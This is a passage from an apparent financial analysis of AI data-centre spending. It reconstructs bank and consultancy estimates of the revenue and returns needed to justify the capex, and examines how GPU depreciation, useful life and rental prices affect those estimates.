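The ratio hasn't changed, so the requirement tripled because capex did. The reason isn't a bigger forecast of computing. Bain's 2026 model has $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion buying nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, according to Dina, which works out at $33–43 billion per gigawatt. In 2025, $500 billion a year for five years would have bought 200 gigawatts at $12.5 billion each. (The 2025 chapter calls the 200 gigawatts a total and the press release calls them incremental. If they were a total, and included the roughly 80 gigawatts that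 the 2026 figures imply already existed, the cost was about $21 billion per gigawatt.)

Memory and construction have become more expensive, but higher prices alone probably don't explain why Bain's cost per gigawatt tripled in one year. The 2025 figure may have left out most of the chips. In Goldman's forecast for 2026, buildings and power make up about 35% of AI capex, and 35% of Bain's new cost per gigawatt is $12–15 billion, very close to the old cost. This is a guess, and Bain's 2025 wording ("data centers with the computing power needed") suggests that it meant to include the chips. At the 2026 cost, the 200 gigawatts in Bain's 2025 forecast would take $1.3–1.7 trillion a year. If that spending is 25% of revenue, the revenue required is $5.3–6.9 trillion, or about $6 trillion.

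The $1.5 trillion forecast for 2031 is close to Goldman Sachs's baseline of $1.6 trillion for the same year. But Goldman derives its baseline from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's sales and doesn't forecast adoption or demand, so the agreement doesn't make the revenue any more likely.

To estimate revenue, Bain switched from counting customers' savings to counting what AI providers could sell. By 2031, it expects $200–400 billion from consumers, through subscriptions and advertising, and $1–1.4 trillion from businesses, for uses such as software development, marketing and customer service. The business range includes the $1.2 trillion Bain found in 2025, so its view of what businesses would pay for AI hardly changed in a year when its capex forecast tripled. The published gap of $4.2 trillion uses the top of both ranges, and using the bottom gives $4.8 trillion.

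Bain names four ways to fill the gap, and Dina gives amounts for three of them. Chatbots that carry advertisements and replace much of web search could add $100–200 billion or more. Self-driving vehicles, drones and other industrial automation are a $400 billion opportunity. "Physical AI", which covers robots, simulations and digital twins (detailed computer models of real machines or factories), could be worth $900 billion. These three add up to about $1.5 trillion. The remaining $2.7 trillion, or 45% of the total requirement, would have to come from the fourth source, products that don't exist yet. Bain's examples include AI-driven drug discovery and new battery materials.

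The $900 billion figure, which assumes that AI cuts R&D and manufacturing costs by 10%, has the same problem as in 2025. If $900 billion is the full saving, which implies costs of $9 trillion, it would count as AI revenue only if manufacturers paid all of it to their AI suppliers.

Bain also estimates that funding the build-out would take about one extra percentage point of global GDP growth a year. After five years, that would make the world economy about 5% bigger than otherwise, or about $6 trillion on a world GDP of roughly $120 trillion. This matches the required revenue only if the sellers of AI collect the entire gain.

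Unlike the gap in the 2025 report, this one remains under a different ratio. In the $100 billion example, level spending of $1.5 trillion a year requires $2.1 trillion of provider revenue or $4.3 trillion from end customers. The requirement in 2031 would be somewhat lower, since the older equipment then in use would have cost less. Bain's $1.2–1.8 trillion for existing uses is mostly what end customers would pay, so the closer comparison is with the $4.3 trillion, and it would cover less than half of that. Bain's *Technology Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI must open up new sources of growth as well as raise productivity on existing tasks. That conclusion is reasonable if companies do spend the $1.5 trillion a year, but they could also respond to weak sales by spending less.

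### Goldman Sachs' $1 trillion of profit

Snider's estimate, from a January 2026 note to clients, is about profit. *AI may generate only half the profit needed to justify the investment* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the main passage. Analysts then expected the hyperscalers' capex to average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. Snider wrote that the companies would need profits of over $1 trillion a year to maintain the returns on capital that their investors were used to. The consensus forecast for their 2026 profits was $450 billion.

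Goldman estimated that these companies' profits had been two or three times what they invested. Snider's figure of $1 trillion applies the low end of that ratio to the new spending level of $500 billion. The high end would give $1.5 trillion.

The profits and capex in Snider's estimate are for whole companies. The $450 billion of profit includes what Google earns from search advertising and what Amazon earns from its shops, and most of it would exist without any AI data centres. The $1 trillion is therefore not the amount AI must earn, and it isn't comparable to Bain's $2 trillion, which is revenue. Snider's estimate implies about $550 billion a year of extra profit. If a quarter of each additional dollar of sales became profit, the companies would need $2.2 trillion of additional sales to produce it.

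This is also a much harder test than breaking even. Profit is what remains after depreciation, so the $1 trillion already excludes the cost of the equipment. A 10% ROIC on the three years' total capex of $1.5 trillion would be $150 billion a year. Snider's standard requires several times as much because it is based on years when these companies made a lot of money from software and advertising that needed comparatively few data centres.

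A company can fail the test even when its AI investment earns the return its investors require. For example, a company might spend $100 million a year on equipment and make $200 million in profit, mostly from advertising. Suppose it adds $100 million a year of capex on AI equipment that lasts five years, so that it has about $250 million invested in that equipment on average. If this investment earns the required 10%, annual profit rises to $225 million while capex doubles to $200 million, and the ratio of profit to capex falls from 2 to about 1.1.

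Because Snider's measure uses the whole company's profit, it includes the benefits of AI spending that improves or protects existing products. Bain's count of AI sales could miss these benefits entirely. For example, if Google spends money on AI so that people don't leave its search engine for a chatbot, the benefit shows up as advertising profit that it would otherwise have lost.

Snider argued that some of the big spenders would earn enough and others wouldn't, and that the chance that all of them would succeed was shrinking as they competed with each other. He didn't conclude that AI was a bubble, and in the same note Goldman forecast a 12% return for the S&P 500 index of large American companies in 2026.

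He expected AI spending to beat the consensus in 2026 but to grow more slowly than before. Spending beat the consensus by a wide margin, but it also grew faster. On Vanguard's figures, hyperscaler capex rose 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026. With about $1.1 trillion expected in 2027, the three-year average is now around $764 billion instead of $500 billion. Annual profit of twice that average, the same ratio as before, would be more than $1.5 trillion.

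## Revenue needed for a target return at JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley

Bain and Snider base their standard on past performance and never state a required return. JPMorgan starts with a 10% return and another team at Goldman Sachs starts with 15%, and each works out the revenue needed to produce it. Both banks calculate their percentages in unusual ways, which makes their answers harder to check. Morgan Stanley works in the opposite direction, from assumed revenue to a return.

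### JPMorgan's $650 billion

JPMorgan strategists estimated in a November 2025 report that a 10% return on their modelled AI investments through 2030 would need about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity", in a passage quoted in Switzer's *The scary numbers*. That is 0.58% of world GDP, and they also convert it into monthly payments from iPhone and Netflix users. The figure is an aside in the report, which covers how companies would finance AI data centres and is mostly about debt markets. Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025) names Tarek Hamid as the lead strategist.

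The required revenue of $650 billion a year is about 13% of the modelled investment, which is a little over $5 trillion. A borrower who pays 13% of the original loan each year at 10% interest repays it in about 15 years. If the $650 billion is a capital charge, then JPMorgan has assumed that chips and buildings last 15 years on average and cost nothing to run. With a five-year life, the capital charge would double to $1.3 trillion a year.

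JPMorgan seems to have used a simpler calculation, though. *JPMorgan Says Michael Burry Is Dead Wrong About AI* (Duprey, 2025) reports that the bank also calculated the revenue needed for other returns, including $360 billion at 6% and $810 billion at 12%. Those figures don't fit a capital charge based on a 15-year life. Part of any capital charge repays the original sum, and that part doesn't shrink when investors accept a lower return, so the charge at 6% would still be $515 billion. The table compares JPMorgan's results with those from three methods, in billions of dollars a year.

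| Required return | JPMorgan | $5 trillion repaid over 15 years | Return on $5 trillion, never repaid | Never repaid, with returns owed from the date of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 360 | 515 | 300 | 359 |
| 10% | 650 | 657 | 500 | 651 |
| 12% | 810 | 734 | 600 | 815 |

The last column uses JPMorgan's forecast that yearly funding needs will rise from about $700 billion in 2026 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, and assumes they rise by the same amount each year. Investors are owed a return on each year's spending from the middle of that year. At a 10% return, the $5.25 trillion spent grows to $6.5 trillion owed by the end of 2030, and a year's return on that amount is $650 billion. Other assumptions might produce similar numbers, but these come within 1% of JPMorgan's figure at all three rates.

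If this reconstruction is right, JPMorgan's calculation includes no depreciation or operating costs. The $650 billion is then closer to profit than to revenue, because it is what investors must receive each year after the owners have paid for electricity, staff and replacement equipment. Replacement alone could cost $700 billion a year, if 70% of the $5 trillion buys equipment that lasts five years. Better chips would make the same amount of computing cheaper to replace, but even at half the price, replacement would cost $350 billion a year.

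The capital-charge formula gives about $1.1 trillion a year at a 10% return if the other 30% of the money buys buildings that last 15 years. That figure excludes operating costs and whatever AI companies need to keep when they resell the computing. The $650 billion is therefore much too low an estimate of the sales needed to justify $5 trillion of spending.

An endless stream of revenue is also hard to reconcile with the strategists' own worries. They wrote that their biggest fear was a repeat of the telecoms boom, when revenue grew too slowly to justify continued investment in fibre. Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend, says $650 billion in annual revenue* adds that the report warned that an efficiency breakthrough could leave the industry with too much capacity. Either event would hurt investors most if their return depended on sales many decades away.

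Estrada reports that JPMorgan has since raised its investment estimate from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. At the same ratio of revenue to investment, the required revenue rises to about $700 billion. In the same update, JPMorgan forecasts $650 billion of hyperscaler capex in 2026, which matches the earlier revenue figure only by coincidence.

Later accounts have changed the meaning of the $650 billion in two ways. Aliaga (2026), in *How is AI being monetized?*, an article for J.P. Morgan Asset Management, calls it the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current AI investments". The article has just put hyperscaler capex for the year at $533 billion, so a reader could easily think that this is the investment the $650 billion refers to. At JPMorgan's 13% ratio of revenue to investment, $533 billion of capex needs only $69 billion a year. Switzer takes the 10% to mean that the companies would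 be "10% profitable", which sounds like a profit margin. A 10% margin on $650 billion of sales is $65 billion, or a return of 1.3% on $5 trillion.

### Goldman Sachs' $1.42 trillion

Goldman's calculation, from September 2026, is much more detailed. Eric Sheridan, who leads the bank's internet and technology team, estimated what six companies would have to earn from the AI computing capacity they are paying for in 2026 and 2027. The six are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and the rocket company SpaceX, which now also sells computing. According to 赵's *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, they will spend $1.73 trillion on this capacity over the two years and need about $1.42 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030 to earn a 15% return on invested capital (ROIC).

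张 lists most of the inputs in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*. A gigawatt of capacity costs $42 billion to build and $836 million a year to operate. Computing equipment accounts for 70% of the capex and lasts five years, while land and buildings account for 30% and last 15 years. These inputs are enough to reproduce the result.

| Line | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, 2026 and 2027 | Sum for the six companies | $1,726 billion |
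| Capacity | Capex / $42 billion per gigawatt | 41.1 gigawatts |
| Depreciation of equipment | 70% of capex / 5 years | $241.6 billion a year |
| Depreciation of buildings | 30% of capex / 15 years | $34.5 billion a year |
| Operating cost | 41.1 gigawatts × $0.836 billion | $34.4 billion a year |
| Operating profit after tax | 15% × $863 billion | $129.5 billion a year |
| Operating profit before tax | After-tax profit / 0.79 | $163.9 billion a year |
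| Required revenue | Depreciation + operating cost + profit before tax | $474.4 billion a year |
| Required revenue, 2028–2030 | Yearly revenue × 3 | $1.42 trillion |

The 21% tax rate is an inference from the two profit figures 赵 gives. Goldman's estimate of the yearly revenue needed runs from about $465 billion to $476 billion. It probably varies because Goldman assumes that customers use only 60% of the capacity in 2028, 80% in 2029 and 85% in 2030, and idle chips need less electricity.

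The $1.42 trillion covers three years of revenue from equipment that lasts five years. Over all five years, the same assets would have to bring in about $2.4 trillion. Depreciation makes up 58% of the required revenue, so the assumed life of the chips matters more than the target return.

Goldman's operating cost of $836 million per gigawatt is low, at roughly what electricity alone would cost. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $876 million at ten cents each. Goldman has no line for a cloud company's software engineers, researchers and sales staff, and the published totals leave no room for their pay. If those people cost 20% of revenue, the six companies would need about $593 billion in revenue a year.

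Much of the revenue would come from businesses that resell the computing. If AI companies paid all of the $474 billion and spent half their sales on computing, their customers would have to pay them about $950 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because Google and Meta use a lot of their capacity for their own products, where no reseller adds a margin.

The cost per gigawatt is an average across very different machines. Goldman calculated it from what chip companies expect to sell. 张 reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $25 billion per gigawatt for its Blackwell systems and $40 billion for Rubin, the next generation, while AMD, its main rival, expects $15–20 billion. If $40 billion of Nvidia equipment is 70% of the cost of a data centre, a gigawatt of Rubin costs $57 billion and needs about $15 billion of revenue a year to earn Goldman's target return, compared with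 Goldman's average of $11.6 billion.

Goldman tried costs from $34 billion to $51 billion per gigawatt, which hardly changed the total for the six companies. It held total capex fixed, so at a higher cost the companies get fewer gigawatts and pay less for electricity. Total capex has much more effect. Since the start of 2026, analysts have raised their combined capex forecasts for 2026 and 2027 by about 66% for the five companies that were already publicly listed. The revenue that Goldman's method requires would have risen by about the same percentage.

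### What Goldman's 15% is a percentage of

In Goldman's main case, after-tax profit of $129.5 billion is a 15% return on $863 billion, the average of the two years' capex. 张 confirms that Goldman uses average annual capex as the base. The companies will have spent $1.73 trillion over the two years, and the same profit is a 7.5% return on that total. A 15% return on the total would need twice the profit, which is Goldman's 30% case, with revenue of about $1.9 trillion over the three years.

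The smaller base is partly defensible, because analysts often calculate ROIC on the value of assets after depreciation, and these assets lose value quickly. If their value falls evenly over the periods Goldman assumes, it averages $1.04 trillion during the first five years, and $129.5 billion is 12.5% of that. Goldman's method still exaggerates the return under this definition, but by less.

The internal rate of return avoids the choice of base. It is the discount rate at which the cash an investment brings in is worth what the investment cost. In Goldman's main case, the companies spend $1,726 billion and then collect about $406 billion a year after tax. This is the $129.5 billion of profit plus $276 billion of depreciation, which is added back because it isn't a cash cost. The rates in the table are based on five years of this cash, starting a year after the spending. The table shows one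 rate if the buildings are still worth their remaining book value of $345 billion after five years, and another if they are worth nothing.

| Goldman's ROIC | Return on the full outlay | Revenue, 2028–2030 | Internal rate of return, buildings keep their value | Internal rate of return, buildings worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $0.93 trillion | 0% | −7% |
| 15% | 7.5% | $1.42 trillion | 10.5% | 5.6% |
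| 30% | 15% | $1.91 trillion | 20% | 17% |

Goldman's own totals for the first and last rows are slightly lower. 赵 gives $920 billion for the 0% case, and 张 gives a range of $908 billion to $1.89 trillion.

A company that reached Goldman's threshold would therefore earn about 10% if its buildings could house another generation of chips. That return is a common requirement for this kind of investment, though well below the stated 15%. If newer chips need so much more power and cooling that the old buildings are useless, the return falls below 6%, and many investors would have preferred to invest elsewhere.

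Goldman strategists put the break-even point at $300 billion of yearly AI revenue, an estimate that 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026) attributes to the analyst Ryan Hammond. Sheridan's 0% case comes to about $307 billion a year. The two analysts may have used different companies and periods, but Hammond's number looks like the revenue that would cover depreciation and running costs and leave investors with no return.

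Snider's test is much harder to pass because it implied about $550 billion a year of extra profit, while Sheridan's main case needs less than $130 billion after tax. The second figure is lower mostly because Sheridan asked only whether the new equipment would earn a moderate return.

张 reports that Goldman designed the exercise partly to answer investors who feared returns might be negative. The bank thinks the companies are almost certainly earning more than 15% on the equipment they already have. According to 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026), Goldman also says customers currently pay well above the long-run price of computing that it assumes. Both points, along with the large order backlogs cloud companies report, make the threshold look easy to reach, but the 2023–2025 build-out was much smaller, costing $633 billion in total, and its owners have been selling computing during a shortage.

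The companies' own statements are even more optimistic. Amazon told investors that its servers and networking equipment break even in about three years and last five or six. If they bring in the same cash every year, their internal rate of return is about 20% over five years or 24% over six. Oracle expects its large projects to settle at a return on invested capital near the top of a 20–30% range. SpaceX said that its spending on AI computing currently pays for itself in about a year. At a cost of $42 billion per gigawatt, that would take $42 billion of cash per gigawatt in one year, more than three times the revenue Goldman estimates is required. SpaceX may build for less or leave out part of the cost. Either way, a payback time based on prices during a shortage is a poor guide to what a data centre will earn in 2030.

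Goldman excluded leases, third-party computing contracts and special-purpose vehicles (separate companies set up to own and finance a project), though the same customers will have to cover these costs. 赵 puts such commitments across the AI industry at about $3 trillion. Many of them are rents due over a long period, so they can't simply be added to the $1.73 trillion, but tenants will need revenue to pay them.

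Goldman also expects the six companies to spend another $4.14 trillion from 2028 to 2030. At the earlier period's ratio of required revenue to capex, that spending would require a further $3.4 trillion of revenue, much of it after 2030. Suppose that each year's equipment starts earning the year after its purchase and that spending is level at $1.38 trillion a year. In 2030 the companies would then need $474 billion for the equipment bought in 2026 and 2027 and about $760 billion for the equipment bought in 2028 and 2029, or $1.2 trillion in total, excluding equipment bought before 2026. The $1.42 trillion figure is therefore too low as an estimate of all the AI revenue these companies need in 2028–2030.

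### Morgan Stanley's returns per gigawatt

Morgan Stanley's figures, also from September 2026, look like the strongest evidence that the spending will pay off. 李 reports the bank's estimates for three ways of earning money from a gigawatt of computing in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*. A hyperscaler can rent out the chips. An AI company can run its own model, on equipment it owns or on equipment it rents, and charge other businesses for access.

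| Business | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | ROIC |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips | $23 billion | 31% |
| Selling model access on owned equipment | $30.4 billion | 46% |
| Selling model access on rented equipment | $40.5 billion | 25% |

These aren't required revenues. Morgan Stanley chose a level of revenue and calculated the return that would follow. The revenue depends on how much customers pay and how much of the capacity they use:

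Revenue per gigawatt = number of chips × hours in a year × share of hours sold × price per hour

Suppose that each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws two kilowatts. A gigawatt then runs 500,000 chips, and $23 billion a year is $46,000 per chip. The owner would collect that by charging $5.25 an hour if customers rented every chip all the time, or $6.56 if they rented 80% of the hours. The owner gets a 31% return if those prices hold, but the 31% figure is not evidence that they will.

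These returns aren't directly comparable with Goldman's 15%, because Morgan Stanley seems to divide profit by the whole capital outlay, while Goldman divides by half of it. For model access on owned equipment, Morgan Stanley estimates an after-tax profit of $17.9 billion per gigawatt. That is a 46% return on about $39 billion, which is close to the full cost of a gigawatt in Goldman's estimate. Goldman's 15% is therefore equivalent to 7.5% on the whole outlay, compared with Morgan Stanley's 31% for renting out chips. Goldman's threshold requires about half the revenue per gigawatt that Morgan Stanley assumes for renting out chips, but the return is only a quarter as high because depreciation and running costs don't fall with revenue.

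If Morgan Stanley's $23 billion is close to what owners can charge today, the price of computing could fall by half and they would still meet Goldman's threshold. A fall of about two-thirds would leave them with only enough to cover depreciation and running costs. As 赵 concludes from the same figures, the revenue target is mathematically achievable if prices stay near their current level. But by 2030 the industry will have several times as much capacity, which could end the shortage behind those prices. Hourly prices for a given chip also tend to fall as better chips arrive.

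The 46% return also seems to leave out most of the cost of developing and selling a model. At a 21% tax rate, a profit of $17.9 billion after tax is $22.7 billion before tax, which leaves $7.7 billion of costs out of revenue of $30.4 billion. If renting out chips ties up the same $39 billion of capital, a 31% return also leaves costs of $7.7 billion. So the company that sells model access earns $7.4 billion more from each gigawatt and apparently spends nothing extra to get it. AI companies also pay researchers and sales staff, and they use a great deal of computing to train new models, which brings in no revenue during training. Morgan Stanley may cover these costs elsewhere, but the 46% is the return on a gigawatt that serves paying customers with a finished model.

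The 25% return is harder to interpret because a company that rents its equipment has little of its own capital invested in it. If the company pays $23 billion to rent a gigawatt and sells $40.5 billion of model access, it keeps $17.5 billion before tax, or $13.8 billion after. For that to be a 25% return, Morgan Stanley must be counting about $55 billion of capital, perhaps including the value of the rented equipment or the cost of developing the model. The 25% also depends on the renter selling a third more per gigawatt than the company that owns its equipment. If the renter sold the same $30.4 billion as the owner, it would keep $5.8 billion after tax, and its return on the same capital would fall to about 11%.

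Morgan Stanley's company-wide forecasts imply that the average gigawatt will earn much less. The bank expects Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to expand from about 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 to 144 gigawatts in 2028. At $23 billion each, the additional 108 gigawatts would bring in $2.5 trillion a year. But the bank forecasts that the four companies' combined operating cash flow will rise by about $490 billion, from $739 billion in 2026 to $1.23 trillion in 2028. Its assumptions for renting out chips imply that each gigawatt produces roughly $18 billion of cash a year after tax. If only half of the new gigawatts began earning after 2026, they alone would add almost $1 trillion, twice the forecast increase.

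Some of that difference has ordinary explanations. New data centres take time to fill, and the four companies use much of their capacity to train models or improve products such as search. Morgan Stanley's rental figures are also for Nvidia's GB300, a leading chip that may earn more than the custom chips the bank expects to make up 66% of new capacity by 2028. But the gap is too large to justify multiplying the $23 billion by all the gigawatts under construction.

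*Beyond the Numbers* (2026), by the stockbroker LPL Financial, models a whole cloud business instead of a single gigawatt and finds a lower return. An average hyperscaler's cloud division earns an ROIC in the mid-teens, based on consensus forecasts in which its revenue grows by more than 30% a year from 2025 to 2030. At 30% a year, revenue in 2030 would be 3.7 times its 2025 level.

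## How long AI chips earn money

Sheridan's Goldman Sachs calculation assumes that computing equipment lasts five years. If it lasted three, the six companies would need about $635 billion of revenue a year, instead of $474 billion, to make the same profit. Nobody knows how long today's chips will earn money, and people who argue about a chip's life often mean different things by "life".

A chip's accounting life is the period over which its owner depreciates it. Its physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when the owner would do better to switch it off or replace it. Required revenue depends on the economic life.

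Goldman Sachs gives the example of a $50,000 chip with an accounting life of five years, which adds $10,000 of depreciation a year. Suppose better chips make it uneconomic after three years. The remaining $20,000 of its cost has not yet been depreciated, and there is no more revenue to cover it. Investors who wanted a 10% return lose more, because they expected about $13,200 a year for five years, and the two missing payments are worth $22,900 at the end of the third year.

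The loss may not appear in the accounts for a while. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains that US rules require a company to write equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the remaining book value. If the $50,000 chip had two years left and would bring in $10,000 in each, it would pass this test, although at a 10% discount rate that cash is worth only $17,400. Companies also usually apply the test to groups of assets, so cash from good chips can make up for a shortfall from bad ones.

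Physical life is the easiest of the three to settle. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites replacement records from a research cluster called Delta, whose operators replaced about 0.4% of their A100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2020) and 0.8% of their H100s (its successor) per year. These rates are based on only six replacements and less than five months of H100 data, but evidence from larger fleets also suggests that chips can last for years. Google Cloud kept renting out Nvidia's P100 for nine years after its launch, and Microsoft kept the V100 for eight.

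People also cite a much higher failure rate of 9% a year. It comes from Meta's report on Llama 3, which counted interruptions to the model's training. Most memory errors need only a restart, so that rate is a poor measure of how often chips have to be replaced.

A chip that still makes money can be worth replacing. Suppose a data centre has no spare power and an old chip earns $3,000 a year after running costs. A new chip that uses the same power costs $20,000 and earns $9,000 a year after running costs. Its capital charge over five years at 10% is about $5,300 a year, which leaves about $3,700. This is more than the old chip earns, so the owner should replace it.

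### Goldman's table of useful lives

Goldman's baseline of $7.6 trillion in capital spending for 2026–2031 includes $5.1 trillion for computing equipment, $2.1 trillion for data centres and $0.4 trillion for power. The bank says how long the chips last affects the size of the build-out more than any other variable, because they need replacing sooner than buildings, which last around 20 years, or power equipment, which lasts 25 or more. Its table shows the depreciation on the $5.1 trillion by the end of 2031 for chip lives of three to seven years. The last column below applies the capital-charge formula to $100 of chips.

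| Useful life | Depreciation, 2026–2031 | Left to charge after 2031 | Yearly charge on $100 at a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.99 trillion | $1.11 trillion | $40 |
| 4 years | $3.48 trillion | $1.62 trillion | $32 |
| 5 years | $3.02 trillion | $2.08 trillion | $26 |
| 6 years | $2.60 trillion | $2.50 trillion | $23 |
| 7 years | $2.23 trillion | $2.87 trillion | $21 |

Goldman assumes the same purchases however long the chips last. The $1.8 trillion difference between three-year and seven-year lives is therefore all cost that the longer schedule moves past 2031. The table leaves out the extra chips that companies would have to buy if the old ones stopped being useful sooner.

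The table also assumes straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount each year, and no resale value at the end. Second-hand prices suggest that zero is about right for a chip that is eight years old and slightly too harsh for one that is six. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked eBay listings and found that an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, launched at $12,000 in May 2020, sold for $1,900 in March 2026. The V100, launched at $10,000 two years before the A100, sold for $60. If an owner could sell $100 of chips for $16 after six years, the yearly charge would fall from $23 to $21.

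Three companies that rent out GPUs, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, have loan agreements that bar them from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). For these owners, a chip is worth what it can earn once its first rental contract ends.

### The depreciation dispute

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argues that the big technology companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years. He has called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to National Law Review, he thinks the chips' real life is two to three years, in line with how often companies replace hardware, while the companies use four to six years in their accounts. He estimates that depreciation for 2026–2028 could be $176 billion too low.

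Burry's 2025 estimate looks small next to current spending. On Goldman's baseline, shortening the assumed life of the equipment from six years to three would add about $600 billion of depreciation over those three years. That figure covers buyers worldwide, while Burry was writing about the largest companies. However, it leaves out equipment bought before 2026.

Burry's main evidence is that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen chips stay in use. Both sides can point to company accounts. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the useful lives that five companies assigned to servers in their latest annual reports.

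| Company | Server life | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some equipment | Cut from six to five for some equipment, January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised to 5.5 for most equipment, January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in latest report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in latest report |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five, January 2023 |

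Amazon attributed its cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The cut added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025, while Meta's change, which took effect on the same day, reduced depreciation by $2.9 billion. Because the two companies buy similar hardware but moved in opposite directions, their schedules are weak evidence of how long chips last. The schedules also cover all servers, since none of the five companies reports AI chips separately. Hudson Labs, which tracks company filings, lists several smaller companies that have lengthened their schedules, including the cloud provider DigitalOcean, but many of those servers may do work other than AI. Amazon's cut, though only to five years, is the strongest support for Burry's view from a hyperscaler.

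Zeoli thinks six years is a reasonable life for a chip, but that straight-line depreciation still makes profits look better than they are because it spreads the cost evenly while a chip earns most of its money early. Sum-of-years-digits depreciation instead charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year of a six-year life, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21 in the last. For a $40,000 chip, the annual charge falls from about $11,400 to about $1,900, compared with $6,667 every year under straight-line depreciation.

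The choice of depreciation method matters because most chips in use are new. It would hardly matter if a company owned as many old chips as new ones. In Zeoli's model, straight-line depreciation equals 31% of the cash the chips earn when the installed base grows by 50% a year, and 40% when it doesn't grow. Cloud companies could therefore lose about nine points of margin just because their spending levelled off. Burry could be right that today's profits are overstated even if he is wrong about the three-year life.

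### What older chips rent for

Rental prices are better evidence of a chip's economic life than the accounts are, although the available price series measure different things. Spot prices are for computing rented at short notice, while contract prices are for commitments of about a year and are usually lower. The figures below are for an H100, in dollars per hour.

| Date | Price | Measure | Reported by |
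|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over 8.00 | Rental price | Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | 4.77 | Spot | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | 3.60 | Spot | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| September 2026 | 2.75 | Spot | Zeoli |
| October 2026 | 2.74 | Actual transactions | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | 3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |

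SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that contract prices rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. The last two rows, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), show that advertised prices can overstate what customers pay. They were 29% above what customers of smaller cloud companies paid in the same month.

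The A100 has a longer record. Amazon began renting it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and Zeoli finds that it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Power and space cost about $0.40 an hour, so owners still have good reason to keep it running. In August CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs to 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. The chips under that contract may be less than nine years old when it ends, since Nvidia sells each generation for years.

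Older chips can keep earning money because much AI work doesn't need the newest ones. An owner can train a leading model on new chips and later move them to simpler jobs, such as answering routine questions with a small model. SiliconANGLE estimates that reusing chips this way keeps them useful two to three times as long, though perhaps not as long as ordinary processors stayed useful before generative AI.

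Cao and colleagues tested whether old chips are still worth running by building a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s and operating it for a year. Per dollar of GPU purchase price, the V100s produced about 35 times as much text as Nvidia's recent B200 system with a small model, and about three times as much with a much larger one. But they used far more electricity per word, so the cluster makes economic sense only where electricity is cheap.

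This result doesn't help the V100s' first owners much. The cluster is economical because previous owners had already lost 98% or more on the chips. Cheap second-hand chips also compete with newer chips for the simple jobs that are supposed to keep the newer ones useful for longer.

### Whether high rents will last

High rents for older AI chips in 2026 could come from the chips' lasting usefulness or from a shortage of new ones. Goldman doesn't choose between these explanations. It says that rents for A100s and H100s are high enough to suggest lives of five to six years or more, but also that model companies face extreme capacity constraints.

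The case that AI chips hold their value gained support in November. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, reports that Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data publishes daily rental prices, sees rents for some older chips rising as new generations arrive. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that customers were fully using Nvidia's chips in every cloud and that supply would stay tight at least until Nvidia's 2028 financial year ends in January 2028, though Nvidia has an interest in saying so. Duprey adds that Nvidia's Rubin systems could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips when they arrive.

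The shortage already shows signs of easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh reports that Anthropic handed back chips and that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, a fall of 29%. He also thinks that new US curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may free up capacity in the short term. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they didn't need. A few weeks of falling prices don't prove a glut, but they make the 2026 peak a risky basis for a six-year forecast.

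The last weak market is a better guide. In October 2025, an owner who rented out an H100 at $1.70 an hour for 70% of the year would have made about $8,000 after running costs. The chip earned four times its running cost, so owners would have kept it on, and it still had years of economic life left. But rents above running cost keep old chips in use without ensuring that owners recover what they paid. At $8,000 a year, an owner who had paid $40,000 for the chip and its share of the server and network would have needed five years to get the money back, with no return.

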